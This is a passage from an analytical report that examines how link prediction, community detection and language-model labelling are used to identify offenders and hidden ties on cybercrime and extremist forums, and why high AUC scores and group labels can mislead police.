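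The labels used to score the program were also rough. The researchers checked 330 posts by hand, each paired with one random private message to its author, and in 47% of the pairs they could not tell whether the two were related. Among the remaining pairs, the message was related to the post 46% of the time when the timing method had labelled the post as having prompted a message, and 17% of the time when it had not. Some posts may have prompted a different message from the one the researchers read, so the true figures could be higher. Still, the AUC measures how well the program reproduced labels that are often doubtful.

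Overdorf and colleagues say that their method is not accurate enough for anyone to act directly on a post or a user. They suggest that analysts use it to decide what to read first. The method also cannot identify who sent a private message, so it does not show who deals with whom.

### Which pairs are in contact?

Sun and colleagues did try to predict the pairs, using the same Nulled.io leak, and their scores are far higher. They described each pair of members with public information of three kinds:

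- each member's profile, such as the date of joining, reputation, number of profile views and whether the forum had banned the account;
- each member's activity, such as the number of posts, threads started and people replied to;
- what the two had in common, such as shared threads, shared boards and shared contacts.

They mixed the 43,518 pairs who had exchanged private messages with an equal number of random pairs who had not. They then trained seven kinds of classifier on four fifths of the data and tested them on the rest, repeating this so that every pair was tested once. The best, a random forest, was right 94% of the time, with a precision of 92%, a recall of 96% and an AUC of 0.98.

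These results are consistent with the weak link between public and private contact that Overdorf and colleagues found, because random pairs are easy to rule out. Hoheisel, Junger and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Crime Disclosure Patterns in a Large-Scale Cybercrime Forum*, count 299,682 members who ever posted on Nulled.io, half of the membership. If the random pairs came from the whole membership, about three quarters of them included at least one person who had never posted. A program can reject most such pairs without learning anything about relationships.

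A much simpler rule would have done nearly as well as the machine learning. Sun and colleagues report that the 5% of members who were most active in public took part in 79% of private interactions. A random pair has about a 10% chance of including one of those members. On a test with equal numbers of real and random pairs, flagging every pair that includes one of them would therefore be right about 85% of the time. The machine learning was right roughly nine percentage points more often.

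Sun and colleagues also tested pairs that included very active members, and the scores rose slightly, to 94% precision and 97% recall for the best classifier. This would answer the objection well if the unconnected pairs also included very active members, but the description of the test leaves that unclear.

The more useful test would take pairs of people who posted in the same thread and compare those who messaged each other with those who did not. An investigator looking at one vendor and several hundred commenters has to work out which of them messaged the vendor. Sun and colleagues did not report this comparison.

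The public information also came from the whole period of the leak, so some of it may be a result of the private contact. In the VPN sale, the buyer and seller shared a thread only after the deal, when the buyer posted a review. A program that uses this thread detects a past sale rather than forecasting one. That can still help an investigation, but the program would work less well before the sale.

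In a test of evasion, the detector still caught more than 80% of pairs who changed their posting habits at random to hide their contact. This makes sense if the detector mostly recognises active people, since becoming less active would hurt a vendor's business.

### What people post and whom they write to

In 2026, Hoheisel and colleagues, two of whom work for the Dutch police, used the Nulled.io leak to study whether people who post openly about crime also behave differently in private. They cite both prediction studies as earlier uses of the data but do not repeat either.

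The study used a language model, GPT-4.1, to label the opening posts of about 121,000 threads. It labelled 26% as crime-related, 30% as benign and 41% as grey, meaning their legality depended on context. The remaining posts were too unclear to label. On 100 posts that four researchers labelled by hand, the model was right 83% of the time.

The researchers then grouped users by the kind of post they wrote most often and looked at whom they contacted privately. The last row shows each group's share of the users. Private contacts would match these shares if people chose partners at random and every group was equally active.

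| Users who mostly post | Contacts with benign posters | Contacts with crime posters | Contacts with grey posters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign content | 23% | 27% | 50% |
| Crime-related content | 14% | 34% | 51% |
| Grey content | 12% | 25% | 63% |
| *Share of all users* | *24%* | *30%* | *46%* |

People who mostly posted about crime contacted each other only slightly more than expected by chance. Benign posters had 27% of their private contacts with crime posters, almost the same as the 30% expected by chance. A member's public posts are therefore a weak predictor of which kind of member they write to in private. Private contact with people who openly posted about crime was ordinary on this forum, even for members who posted nothing suspicious.

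People with criminal ties can also show no sign of them in their public posts. *Entanglement* (2022) looks at three people on an internet marketing forum whose private conversations showed ties to cybercrime. In public they bought and sold services and discussed marketing like everyone else, and none of the comments the researchers studied hinted at crime. Three people are too few to support a general rule, but any method that uses only public posts would have had trouble identifying them.

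None of these studies used data from Telegram or Discord, so their scores should not be carried over to either.

### Islamic State accounts on Twitter

Klausen, Marks and Zaman checked their predictions against different data in *Finding Extremists in Online Social Networks*, a 2016 preprint. They started from about 5,000 Twitter users who were known members of the Islamic State (ISIS) or had links to many members, and collected the profiles of all those users' followers and everyone they followed. They tried to predict three things.

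| Question | Where the right answer came from | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Will Twitter suspend this account? | Whether the account had gone by 23 September 2015 | 0.83 |
| Do two profiles belong to the same person? | The researchers' own judgement on 168 similar-looking pairs | 0.91 |
| Will a returning user follow a former contact again? | Contact lists of accounts that the matching model had paired | 0.80, or 0.66 for people new to the model |

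The suspension model used the account's age, its numbers of followers and tweets, a few settings, and whether it followed each of 2,376 active accounts from the original ISIS-linked list. It did not use the content of tweets. Of the listed accounts, 81 affected the prediction. Following any of 38 raised the predicted chance of suspension, and following any of the other 43 lowered it. Klausen and colleagues found no pattern that explained the difference.

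The comparison accounts were those in the same collection that Twitter had not suspended, so they too belonged to people on the original list or their contacts. Because the test did not include ordinary Twitter users, the AUC does not measure how often the model would flag somebody with no connection to ISIS.

Suspension by Twitter, which the model predicts, is also an uncertain sign of extremism. Klausen and colleagues did not know why Twitter had suspended any account, and assumed that the reason was extremist material because of the other accounts they were connected to. Some may have been suspended for spam or harassment, and Twitter surely missed some ISIS supporters.

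At the threshold the researchers chose, the model caught about 60% of suspended accounts and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. Only 5.4% of the accounts had been suspended, so that works out to about 20,000 correct flags and 60,000 wrong ones. Of the wrongly flagged accounts the researchers examined, a few clearly belonged to ISIS supporters whom Twitter had missed, but many belonged to researchers, journalists or people who were hard to place. One was a pornography account that followed none of the ISIS-linked accounts.

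Matching a new account to an old one worked better. Suspended users often came back under a similar name, because they wanted their followers to find them again. The model compared two profiles on four points: the screen name, the display name, the profile picture and the banner. It turned them into a score as follows, and the banner turned out not to matter:

score = −8.05 + 2.94 × (screen name similarity) + 7.05 × (display name similarity) + 1.88 (if the pictures match)

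Similarity runs from 0 to 1, and the logistic function turns the score into a probability. Two accounts with the same display name, screen names that are 0.8 similar and different pictures score 1.35, a probability of 0.79. That is just above the researchers' threshold of 0.782, so the model would classify them as the same person. The display name is weighted so heavily that two strangers with the same common name could easily be matched if their screen names were also alike. This risk is lower among a few thousand ISIS-linked accounts than across all of Twitter.

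The 0.91 comes from the pairs that the researchers judged by hand. The model was almost perfect on the whole set of labelled pairs, but this is close to circular, because the researchers had labelled many pairs as different people on the basis of their unlike names and pictures. The model also seems to miss more true matches than the researchers expected. The collection included 95 pairs in which both profiles definitely belonged to the same person, because they came from one account before and after a change of name or picture. The researchers expected the model to find more than 80% of true matches, but it found 62 of these 95, or 65%.

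The third model predicted which former contacts a returning user would follow again. Its AUC was 0.80 when the training data included other choices by the same user and 0.66 when the user was new. Nearly half of the model's gain over guessing therefore came from learning the habits of particular people. Sun and colleagues may have had the same advantage on Nulled.io, since a very active vendor would appear in many pairs and they do not report a test on members absent from the training data.

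Even so, weak predictions can help police to find someone they already know about. Klausen and colleagues simulated a search for 15 returning users. At each step, the searcher downloaded up to 5,000 followers of one former contact and looked for the missing person among them. When the searcher used the refollowing model to order the contacts, the search never took more than seven failed downloads. With a random order, one search took more than a thousand. But the simulation assumed that every user had returned and that the searcher would recognise the new account. The users also came from the same set of ISIS accounts used to train the refollowing model.

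These results do not all have the same standing. The abstract of the 2018 journal version, also titled *Finding Extremists in Online Social Networks*, describes the account matching and the search but does not mention predicting suspensions.

### Picking out the important members

Police may care less about a particular pair than about who runs the trade. Boekhout and colleagues (2024) had unusually good data for checking this on the drug market Evolution. From May 2014 the site displayed how many sales each vendor had made, so the researchers could rank forum users in a given month and then see who sold the most before the market closed.

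The network linked two users if they had posted in the same thread within ten posts and one month of each other, and the link was stronger if the reply came quickly. It also linked everyone who posted in a thread to the person who started it. These links are weak evidence of a relationship, but they can still be used to rank people if they show whose posts many others are likely to have seen.

Boekhout and colleagues compared four network measures with three simple counts: posts written, threads started, and replies received in those threads. They checked how many of the most successful fifth of vendors were among the top 20% of users on each measure. Picking users at random would find 20% of these vendors. The reply count was the best single measure. It found up to two thirds of the vendors who were already successful, and fewer of those who would succeed later. Betweenness, the best network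 measure, did about as well from July 2014.

Network analysis added little to the three simple counts. Together, the counts found 94% of the currently successful vendors that betweenness found, and 91% of those who succeeded later. All the measures combined found only about 75% of current top vendors and 65% of future ones. They missed the rest mostly because those vendors posted very little.

The network did add information about members who posted moderately, between 10 and 100 times. Among these, vendors identified only by betweenness tended to sell more than those identified only by reply count, and the difference seemed larger for future sales. This is the basis for calling betweenness an early warning signal.

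Forum activity is weak evidence for a police unit that can look at only a few people. Of the top 25 users by betweenness in September 2014, 11 had no sales before or afterwards, although some of those were moderators. Only one of the 25 was a vendor who was not yet among the most successful and later became so. The top 25 by replies received included 9 people without sales, but also a vendor who went on to make more than 5,000 sales, the largest future total on either list. Boekhout and colleagues note that police probably lack the resources to investigate even 20% of users. They also caution that the network measures are sensitive to how the links are built, and that police could not tune them on a market that does not publish its sales.

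Researchers who have no sales figures have to decide who is important. For a 2019 Cambridge study, *From playing games to committing crimes*, Hughes, Collier and Hutchings chose 84 "key actors" by hand from about 84,000 active members of a forum for cheating in online games. These were people who shared hacking tools or took part in other activity that might interest police, including some that was legal but could lead to crime. The researchers wanted to find people who might benefit from being steered away from crime, and they state that the work was not meant for police investigations.

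They then used six methods to look for similar members, including a network method that selected anyone connected to at least three key actors. At least three methods identified each of 63 people. The researchers counted 49 of these as confirmed because they used at least 20% of the crime-related words that key actors used. This only checks vocabulary, so a curious teenager or a moderator could pass, and nobody established whether the 49 had done anything wrong.

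The network method contributed to only 11 of the 49, while a clustering method contributed to all of them. The clustering method mostly picked out the busiest people. The group it singled out had written an average of 3,419 posts each, compared with 26 to 115 in the other three groups. This bias towards busy people was likely from the start, because Hughes and colleagues had looked for key actors in threads with many posts. They had also added 25 people partly because those people interacted a lot with key actors already on the list, which gave the network method an advantage it would not have on a new forum.

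## How are suspected groups picked out, and are the groups real?

Once police have found an important vendor, they usually want to know who works with that person. An algorithm can suggest an answer by grouping users who have links to each other or who write about the same things. But both methods will nearly always return groups, whether or not the forum contains any.

### Dividing a network by its links

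The usual tool is the Louvain method, which takes its name from the Belgian university where its inventors worked. Five of the seven earlier studies that Manatova and colleagues list in their review of online criminal groups used it. The method looks for the division of a network with the highest modularity, a score that compares the links inside groups with the number that chance would produce. Blondel, Guillaume and colleagues (2008), in *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks*, define it as follows:

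Q = 1/(2m) · Σ [A(i, j) − k(i)·k(j)/(2m)], added up over all i and j in the same group

Here m is the number of links in the network, k(i) is the number of links account i has, and A(i, j) is 1 if i and j are linked and 0 otherwise. The term k(i)·k(j)/(2m) is the expected number of links between i and j if each account kept its number of links but linked to others at random. Two accounts with very many links would probably be linked by chance, so a link between them adds less to the score.

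Adding up the pairs group by group gives a version that is easier to use by hand:

Q = Σ [L/m − (D/2m)²], added up over the groups

L is the number of links inside a group, and D is the total degree of its members.

An invented example has six accounts. Ora, Pia and Quin are all linked to one another, and so are Rex, Sam and Tia. One more link joins Quin and Tia, which makes seven links in total (m = 7), so 2m is 14. Quin and Tia each have three links, a degree of 3, and the others each have a degree of 2.

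| Division | Calculation | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone alone | 0 − (4 × 2² + 2 × 3²)/14² | −0.17 |
| Ora and Pia, Quin and Tia, Rex and Sam | 3/7 − (4² + 6² + 4²)/14² | 0.08 |
| Ora, Pia and Quin; Rex, Sam and Tia | 6/7 − (7² + 7²)/14² | 0.36 |
| Everyone together | 7/7 − 14²/14² | 0 |

The two trios score best, as they should. There are only 203 ways to divide six accounts, so a computer could try them all, but that is impossible for a forum with thousands of members. Louvain takes a shortcut:

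1. Every account starts in a group of its own.
2. The algorithm takes the accounts one at a time and calculates how Q would change if the account moved into the group of each of its neighbours. It makes the best move, provided that Q goes up.
3. It goes round the accounts again until no single move raises Q.
4. It turns each group into one node, adds up the links between groups, and starts again with this smaller network.

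Steps 1 to 4 make up one pass, and the algorithm stops when a pass changes nothing. When an account on its own joins a group, Q changes by e/m − k·D/(2m²), where e is the number of links between the account and the group and k is the account's degree. Ora would gain 1/7 − (2 × 2)/98 = 0.10 by joining Pia and 0.08 by joining Quin, so she joins Pia. Pia has no better option and stays. Quin has two links to that pair and joins it, gaining 2/7 − (3 × 4)/98 = 0.16, more than the 0.05 from joining Tia. Rex then joins Sam, and Tia joins both of them. Q is now 0.36. In the next pass the network has only two nodes, and merging them would return Q to 0, so the algorithm stops.

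Louvain does well on artificial networks whose true groups are known. Blondel and colleagues tested it on networks of 128 nodes in four groups of 32. It placed 98% of nodes correctly when each node had about six links outside its own group, but only 67% when each had eight. Lancichinetti and Fortunato (2009), in *Community detection algorithms*, tested several methods on more realistic artificial networks and rated Louvain among the three that performed excellently.

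The Louvain method also found a real social division in Belgium. Blondel and colleagues ran it on the calls of 2.6 million mobile phone customers, without any data on language. It produced 36 groups of more than 10,000 customers, and in all but one of them more than 85% of the members spoke the same language. This is good evidence that the groups reflect something about people's lives, but 10,000 Dutch speakers who tend to phone each other are not an organisation. Peel (2016), in *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks*, warns against treating a recorded attribute such as language as the true answer, because a network can have several sensible divisions.

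Blondel, Guillaume and Lambiotte (2023) acknowledge in *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks: 15 years later* that modularity finds groups even in random networks. A police unit that ran it on a crowd of strangers would still get a list of groups.

The other fault is that modularity favours groups of a certain size. The 2008 paper includes an artificial network of 30 groups of five, arranged in a ring. Each member is linked to the other four in the group, and a single link joins each group to the next. Louvain's first pass finds the 30 groups, but its second pass merges them into 15 groups of ten, because that division has a higher modularity (0.888 against 0.876). Each group of five has a total degree of 22 and the network has 330 links, so two neighbouring groups would be expected to have 22 × 22/660 = 0.73 links between them by chance. They have one, which is more than expected,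 so merging them raises modularity. In a ring of ten such groups, the expected number would be 2.2, and the groups would stay separate.

Whether the Louvain algorithm treats two five-person crews as one gang can depend on how many other people use the forum. Blondel and colleagues suggest that an analyst can use the result of the first pass instead, but on a real forum nobody knows which pass is right.

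### Eighteen algorithms on the same forums

Peel proves that no algorithm can be the best for every community detection task. Manatova and colleagues show how much the choice of algorithm matters in practice. They ran 18 algorithms on five English-language forums, which they describe as hacker forums. One of these, Cardingteam, hosts discussions of credit card fraud, but another, Go4Expert, is mostly for programming help. This table gives the number of groups that six of the algorithms found on three of the forums.

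| Algorithm | How it forms groups | Antionline (11,459 users) | Cardingteam (452 users) | Go4Expert (8,774 users) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPM | Rewards links inside a group and penalises missing ones | 7,439 | 342 | 5,849 |
| Expansion | Grows groups outwards from well-connected cores | 771 | 60 | 986 |
| Infomap | Follows random walks along the links | 169 | 36 | 592 |
| Louvain | Maximises modularity | 15 | 15 | 57 |
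| Leiden | Maximises modularity, with a repair step for badly connected groups | 14 | 14 | 53 |
| BigClam | Estimates how strongly each user belongs to each group | 2 | 3 | 2 |

On Go4Expert, the answer to "how many groups are there?" is anything from 2 to 5,849.

Manatova and colleagues used the Omega index to measure how closely the algorithms' results matched. The index is based on how often two algorithms agree on whether to group a pair of users together. A score of 1 means that the results are identical, and 0 means that they match no better than chance. Across the five forums, the average score for all pairs of algorithms ranged from 0.083 on Go4Expert to 0.209 on Cardingteam.

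These averages include some algorithms that lump nearly everyone together, so they make the better algorithms look slightly worse than they are. Louvain and Leiden consistently produced similar groups, but this is weak evidence that the groups are real, because both algorithms maximise modularity and so are likely to make the same mistakes.

In place of ground truth, the researchers used measures of the groups' shape, including one they invented, the "triplet hub potential". It is high when one member of a group has links to nearly all the others. Expansion scored a perfect 1.0 on four forums and 0.999 on the fifth. As the researchers say, this is unsurprising, because Expansion looks for hubs first and then builds groups around them.

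Linking everyone in a thread probably shaped the groups too, because it turns each thread into a set of people who are all linked to one another, which is the pattern these algorithms detect. A group may therefore be little more than the people who posted in one long thread, and most people who share a thread never message each other in private.

The one group that Manatova and colleagues examined in detail fits this description. On Exetools, a forum for people who take software apart to see how it works, Expansion grouped several people who had posted in a thread of more than 5,000 comments about an open-source debugger, a tool for examining how a program runs. One member had developed the debugger, at least three others gave feedback and suggested improvements, and another was also associated with it. These people were working together, but police who treated them as suspects would have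 been investigating the development of a tool that the security community has checked and several organisations sponsor. The debugger could help a criminal as well as a malware analyst.

The Leiden algorithm put the same people in separate groups, so an analyst who used only Leiden would have missed the collaboration. Manatova and colleagues recommend running several kinds of algorithm and then reading the threads that a group's members share. This is sensible advice, and it means analysts use the algorithms to find threads worth reading.

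### Grouping people by what they write

Many forum members have few recorded links or none, and an algorithm that relies on links cannot place them. HADES, the system from Hassane Amadou and colleagues, groups people by language instead. The language model BERT produces the embeddings, and a second program compresses each one to 50 numbers. The clustering algorithm HDBSCAN then looks for places where many embeddings lie close together:

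1. It measures how far each user is from the others.
2. It joins users who are within a certain distance of each other, and then shortens that distance step by step, so that loose groups break up into tighter ones.
3. It keeps the groups that survive over a wide range of distances and have at least five members.
4. It leaves everyone else out as an outlier.

Nobody has to choose the number of groups beforehand, which helps on a forum that nobody has mapped. The researchers ran HADES on three forums.

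| Forum | Members | Posts | Groups found | Largest group | One of the smallest groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums | 716,058 | 42.5 million | 56 | General Discussion Hub (260,470) | Phishing Kit Developers (260) |
| Cracked | 897,760 | 3.0 million | 86 | Lounge (289,820) | Dark Market (10) |
| BreachForums | 119,260 | 0.7 million | 52 | General Discussion (19,995) | Underground Markets & Deals (7) |

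The groups vary widely in size. On Cracked, more than 90% of the people HADES grouped are in one group, Lounge, and the next largest group has only 2,561 members. At least 580,000 Cracked members are in no group, and the paper does not explain whether they were outliers or had never posted. More than 80% of the groups on Cracked and BreachForums have fewer than 100 members, and these small groups are the ones HADES was built to find.

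The evidence that the groups are good comes mostly from scores for tidiness. One is the silhouette score, which compares a user's average distance to their own group, a, with their average distance to the nearest other group, b:

s = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

On the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1, a user at an average distance of 2 from their own group and 5 from the next nearest scores (5 − 2)/5 = 0.6. The average with BERT was 0.42 on HackForums and Cracked and 0.48 on BreachForums. These averages indicate moderate separation between the groups, but the score does not identify what separates them, which could be a criminal trade, a taste in games or a habit of writing very short posts.

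Changing the language model changes the groups. On HackForums, BERT led to 56 groups, the smaller All-MiniLM-L6 to 42, and T5 to 39. These figures come from the paper's tables, which its text sometimes contradicts, for example by listing 42 groups for T5 and another model's score for BERT.

BERT also processes only about 400 words at a time, and the researchers do not describe splitting longer profiles. If they didn't split them, a prolific member's embedding may reflect little more than the username, some activity counts and the titles of a few threads.

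### How the groups get their names

A language model, Qwen2.5, gives each group a label of one to four words based on text from 20 randomly chosen members. The researchers repeated this five times for each group to check consistency, and one person judged whether the label matched the main theme.

The HADES paper describes checking 100 different users per group, which is impossible for the many groups with fewer than 100 members. The check uses five samples per group, and in a group of seven all five must contain the same people. The group labels also do not always explain why HADES separated the groups. On Cracked, two small groups are both named "Dark Market" and two are named "Bitcoin Forum".

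The instructions probably also push the labels towards crime. They describe the model as an expert in underground forums, tell it to "avoid overly generic terms", and give "Credential Theft & Account Fraud" as an example of a good answer. They do not include the option of answering that a group is mixed or its theme unclear, so the model has to produce a short, specific name even for 20 people with little in common.

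### Did HADES find groups a year early?

The claim of a year's head start comes from a test that applied the Louvain network method to 16,111 HackForums users linked by shared threads, using data that began in 2017. Hassane Amadou and colleagues report three results.

In 2017, Louvain left more than a third of the users in groups of one, whereas HADES left none. (The paper gives the number of isolated users as both 6,366 and 5,829.) HADES could not produce groups of one because the researchers had set HDBSCAN's minimum group size to five. The fair comparison is with the number of users HDBSCAN left out as outliers, which the paper does not report.

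By 2019, about 75% of the isolated users had joined larger groups in the Louvain results. HADES had already put these users in groups such as "General Discussion Hub" in 2017. But a group of people who talk about nothing in particular will include many who later talk to someone, so putting users there does not predict whom they will meet.

The third result is the most specific. In 2019 Louvain found a group of 3,966 users, which the paper labels C2, and 86% of them had been isolated in 2017. HADES had put 52.94% of these users in a group named "Hacking & Security" that year. This could be impressive, depending on how large that group was.

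The paper does not give the share of all 16,111 users who were in the hacking group. If the share was 10%, future members of C2 were about five times as likely as the average user to be in the group, and HADES had found a real pattern. If it was 50%, the 52.94% of future C2 members in the group is about what a random draw would give. A large hacking group would be unsurprising on a forum named HackForums. When HADES sorted the forum's whole membership over 17 years, a group with the same name had 15,628 members, or about 2%, but those are different people over a different period, so that figure cannot stand in for the missing share.

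The paper also does not report how many members of the 2017 group never joined C2. An analyst in 2017 would have needed that number to know how much to trust the forecast.

A better test would take pairs of users who had no link in 2017 and check whether those in the same HADES group were more likely to be linked by 2019 than equally active pairs in different groups. The researchers could also run HADES on the public posts from the Nulled.io leak and check whether members of the same group messaged each other in private. Until someone does this, the claim of a year's warning is plausible but has little evidence to support it.

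### From a shared subject to a suspect

Hassane Amadou and colleagues acknowledge that they had no ground truth for their groups, and that grouping a novice with an advanced malware developer does not mean the two work together. HADES measures only shared interest, meaning that two people write about the same subject. The researchers treat this as an early sign of collaboration, which means doing something together, such as building a tool, splitting the money or passing on stolen data.

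In the paper's own example, HADES put 495 HackForums members in a group named "Exploit Kit Developers". One had posted a detailed tutorial, with source code, for a program that takes remote control of other people's computers. Another, a novice, was asking how to hide such a program from antivirus software. The novice's question is not innocent, and an officer might reasonably want to read it, but the group's name wrongly implies that the novice has developed an exploit kit.

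A claim can harden like this in four steps:

1. An algorithm finds that 495 accounts write in similar ways about similar things.
2. A paper or a product describes them as a "threat community".
3. A language model names the community after its most serious activity.
4. An officer looks up one account and sees "Exploit Kit Developers" beside its name.

This chain begins with a statement about text that is probably true and ends with a claim about what a person does for a living, for which nobody has gathered any evidence. That can happen without anyone lying or being careless. Other labels could do more damage, such as "Child Exploitation & Porn", which HADES gave to a group of 16 people on BreachForums. The label does not distinguish someone who trades such material from someone who complains about it, and few people would wait for an explanation before judging a member of that group.

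Commercial products can overstate a claim in the same way. Sophos linked people to types of attack through the software flaws they mentioned in posts, and used the Leiden algorithm to sort them into "Communities of Interest". The name is accurate, because people in the same group were interested in the same types of attack and may never have spoken to each other. Yet the title of the page is about identifying "cybercrime masterminds".

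Problems with labels remain even when a group certainly exists. On the messaging app Telegram, people join named groups and channels, so no algorithm has to infer a group's boundaries. In *TeleHunt*, Ricaldi, Asanache and Allodi (2026) followed invitations from one Telegram community to the next and collected 6,022 communities, with messages from 2.39 million users. They used a classifier to identify messages about cybercrime and labelled a community cybercriminal if at least 70% of its recent messages were classified that way. This threshold was met by 3,471 communities.

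The classifier labelled about 99% of individual messages correctly in testing. But when the researchers checked 200 communities by hand, they agreed with the program on the type of crime for only 71% of one half and 74% of the other. Most mismatches were between similar types, such as cyberattacks and fraud tools, which matters little for a survey of the market. Ricaldi and colleagues analysed the data in aggregate and did not label individuals. If police applied a community's label to its members, it would also cover people who wrote only the other 30% of the messages.

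Developers and analysts can reasonably reply that the groups only sort material for a human to read. HackForums has 42.5 million posts, more than any police unit can read. A rough sort that sends an analyst to the right few hundred threads is useful even if many of the people in them turn out to be harmless, and a wrong lead wastes only a few minutes. Hassane Amadou and colleagues present the labels as a guide for analysts, and Manatova and colleagues expect someone to read the threads before drawing conclusions.

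The reply holds only while the output is a reading list, because once the label goes on someone's record without the posts behind it, the next officer cannot tell that it came from a sample of 20 members. Developers could easily reduce this risk by naming groups after subjects instead of people. "Posts about exploit kits" would help an analyst just as much as "Exploit Kit Developers", and it would still be true of the novice.

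## Why can an accurate model still be wrong in most of its flags?

Suppose a forum has 10,000 members, 100 of whom are serious offenders. A model flags 90 of the offenders, a recall of 90%, and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900 members, or 495 people. The police get a list of 585 names, of whom 90 are offenders, so the precision is about 15%.

The model classifies 95% of the members correctly, so a supplier could truthfully advertise it as 95% accurate. A program that flagged nobody would classify 99% of them correctly.

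The arithmetic is easiest to follow as odds:

odds that a flag is correct = (recall ÷ false positive rate) × (real cases ÷ negative cases)

Here the ratio of correct to false flags is (0.90 ÷ 0.05) × (100 ÷ 9,900), or 18 to 99. The first ratio, 18, describes the model and would be the same on any forum where the model worked equally well. The second depends on who is on the forum, which the supplier cannot change.

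| Serious offenders among 10,000 members | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 10 | 9 | about 500 | 2% |

A test with equal numbers of real and negative cases measures the top row. Police work usually happens in the lower ones.

### How common are offenders on a crime forum?

Few forums have a measured base rate. Nulled.io has the best measurement, because Hoheisel and colleagues labelled the opening post of every thread. The rate depends on whether one counts posts or people. About a quarter of the opening posts were crime-related, and 37.5% of the people who started threads wrote at least one of them. But only about 11% of the 299,682 people who posted ever started a thread, so roughly 12,000 people openly disclosed crime in an opening post, which is 4% of everyone who posted and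 2% of all members.

With a base rate of 4%, the model above would have a precision of 43%, which many investigators would welcome. But the 4% includes much more than serious offenders. One post that Hoheisel and colleagues give as an example of crime-related content came from someone who had found the source code of a remote-control program and didn't know how to compile it. They also warn that their label may not match the legal definition of criminal behaviour, since they had no record of what anyone did or was convicted of.

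The figure could be too high or too low. Hoheisel and colleagues did not label replies or private messages, so they missed anyone who disclosed crime only there. But their language model sometimes mislabelled posts, and one wrong label is enough to count a prolific member as having disclosed crime. The share of serious offenders is probably well below 4%, but nobody has measured it.

### Pairs are much rarer than people

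Looking for hidden links is harder than looking for offenders, because the number of pairs among n people is n(n − 1)/2, which grows roughly with the square of n. The 23,666 people in the Brazilian police's offline files form about 280 million pairs, but police had recorded only 35,930 links among these people.

Lopes and colleagues hid 3,593 of those links, and their program was right about 87% of the time on a test with equal numbers of real and false links. If it were right 87% of the time on both real and false links across all the pairs in the files, it would find about 3,126 of the hidden links and raise about 36 million false flags. Roughly one flag in 11,600 would be correct.

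The assumption matters because Lopes and colleagues report one overall accuracy for this task, without separate rates for real and false links. A program that recognised 76% of the real links and 98% of the false ones would also be 87% accurate in the test, and it would raise about 5.6 million false flags. The number could be much lower, but the test is too small to confirm that. Each round contained only 3,593 false links, so one mistake among them corresponds to about 78,000 false flags in the full files.

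Some of the "false" flags would be real contacts that police never recorded. They can't account for many of the 36 million, since that would give every person in the files about 3,000 contacts.

Accuracy is a poor measure here, because a program that always answered "no link" would be right about more than 99.99% of the pairs. *Attribute-Enhanced Similarity Ranking for Sparse Link Prediction* (Mattos, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in networks made up of communities, the most accurate yes-or-no method predicts no links at all if two members of the same community are linked less than half the time. The paper compares link prediction to looking for a needle in a haystack, where even the best candidates are more likely to be wrong than right.

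### Reading only the top of the list

A developer can fairly object that no police unit would read 36 million flags. Analysts raise the threshold and look only at the highest scores. On the forum of 10,000, a higher threshold might cut recall to 30% and the false positive rate to 0.1%. The police would then get about 40 names, and 30 of them would be offenders. They would miss the other 70 offenders, but they could check every name, and three in four would be good leads.

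Following up only the highest-ranked flags is a strong reply to this problem. Berlusconi's team did this when they applied link prediction to the Italian wiretaps, following up only 17 pairs. But the approach depends on the highest-ranked flags being correct more often than the rest, which a developer has to show.

Precision at k shows how often a model's top flags are correct. It is the number of real pairs among the k highest-scoring ones, divided by k. If a unit can check 50 pairs a month and 20 of the top 50 turn out to be real, precision at 50 is 40%. The millions of lower-scoring pairs do not affect this number, because nobody will check them.

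Bi, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Inconsistency among evaluation metrics in link prediction*, compared 25 algorithms on 340 networks and found that different measures often rank the algorithms differently. They recommend a measure such as precision at k when a particular value of k has a practical meaning, such as the eight products a shop recommends to each customer. For a police unit, k is the number of leads it can check. When no such number exists, they recommend AUC together with a measure that gives more weight to the top of the list.

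An investigator often starts with one suspect and wants that person's likely contacts. *Link prediction using low-dimensional node embeddings* (Menand and Seshadhri, 2024) introduces a measure that fits this case. For each person, it ranks everyone else by the model's score, counts the real links among the top k, and divides by k or by the person's number of real links, whichever is smaller. This is generous when a person has fewer than k real links. If a suspect has four hidden contacts and two appear in the top ten, the result is 2/4, or 50%, even though only 20% of the leads are right.

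The scores were still low. These are some of the results on a standard benchmark, a network of scientists who write papers together.

| Method | AUC | Average score for each person's top ten |
|---|---|---|
| HOP-Rec (embedding) | 0.97 | 0.29 |
| BoostNE (embedding) | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| NetMF (embedding) | 0.86 | 0.02 |
| Common neighbours | 0.83 | 0.26 |
| node2vec (embedding) | 0.83 | 0.19 |

A police force that chose between BoostNE and common neighbours by AUC would buy BoostNE and get almost no correct leads.

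### Why the AUC looks so good

The AUC is the probability that a random real link scores higher than a random unlinked pair, and nearly all unlinked pairs are easy to dismiss. Suppose a community of 10,000 members has 10,000 real links among about 50 million pairs, and 100,000 unlinked pairs score higher than every real link. Each real link outscores 99.8% of the unlinked pairs, so the AUC is 0.998, but the first 100,000 flags are all wrong.

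*Evaluating Link Prediction Methods* (Yang, Lichtenwalter and Chawla, 2015) shows where the easy pairs come from. One of its networks links physicists who have worked together, and the task was to predict new collaborations. In that network, 29,898 pairs started working together and 148.2 million did not, a ratio of 1 to 4,955. The hard cases are the 214,616 pairs who shared a collaborator but never worked together. If a researcher balances the test by drawing 29,898 non-collaborating pairs at random, only about 43 of them will be hard cases.

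Even when a method is tested on every pair of people in a network, it can have a high AUC while most of its flags are wrong. Yang and colleagues note that in a network with millions of people, a method with an AUC of 0.99 might never reach a precision of more than a small fraction. The AUC also barely depends on whether a method can tell which of a suspect's contacts' contacts deal with the suspect, which is what an investigator needs to know. When Yang and colleagues removed from the test all the non-collaborating pairs who shared a collaborator, the AUC changed by only 0.2%.

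*Systematic Biases in Link Prediction* (Sinha, Cazabet and Vaudaine, 2018) found that scores fell in more realistic tests that kept the true proportion of unlinked pairs. The paper also reported average precision, which is the precision at each point where a real link appears in the ranked list, averaged over all the real links. Average precision is higher when a method puts real links near the top.

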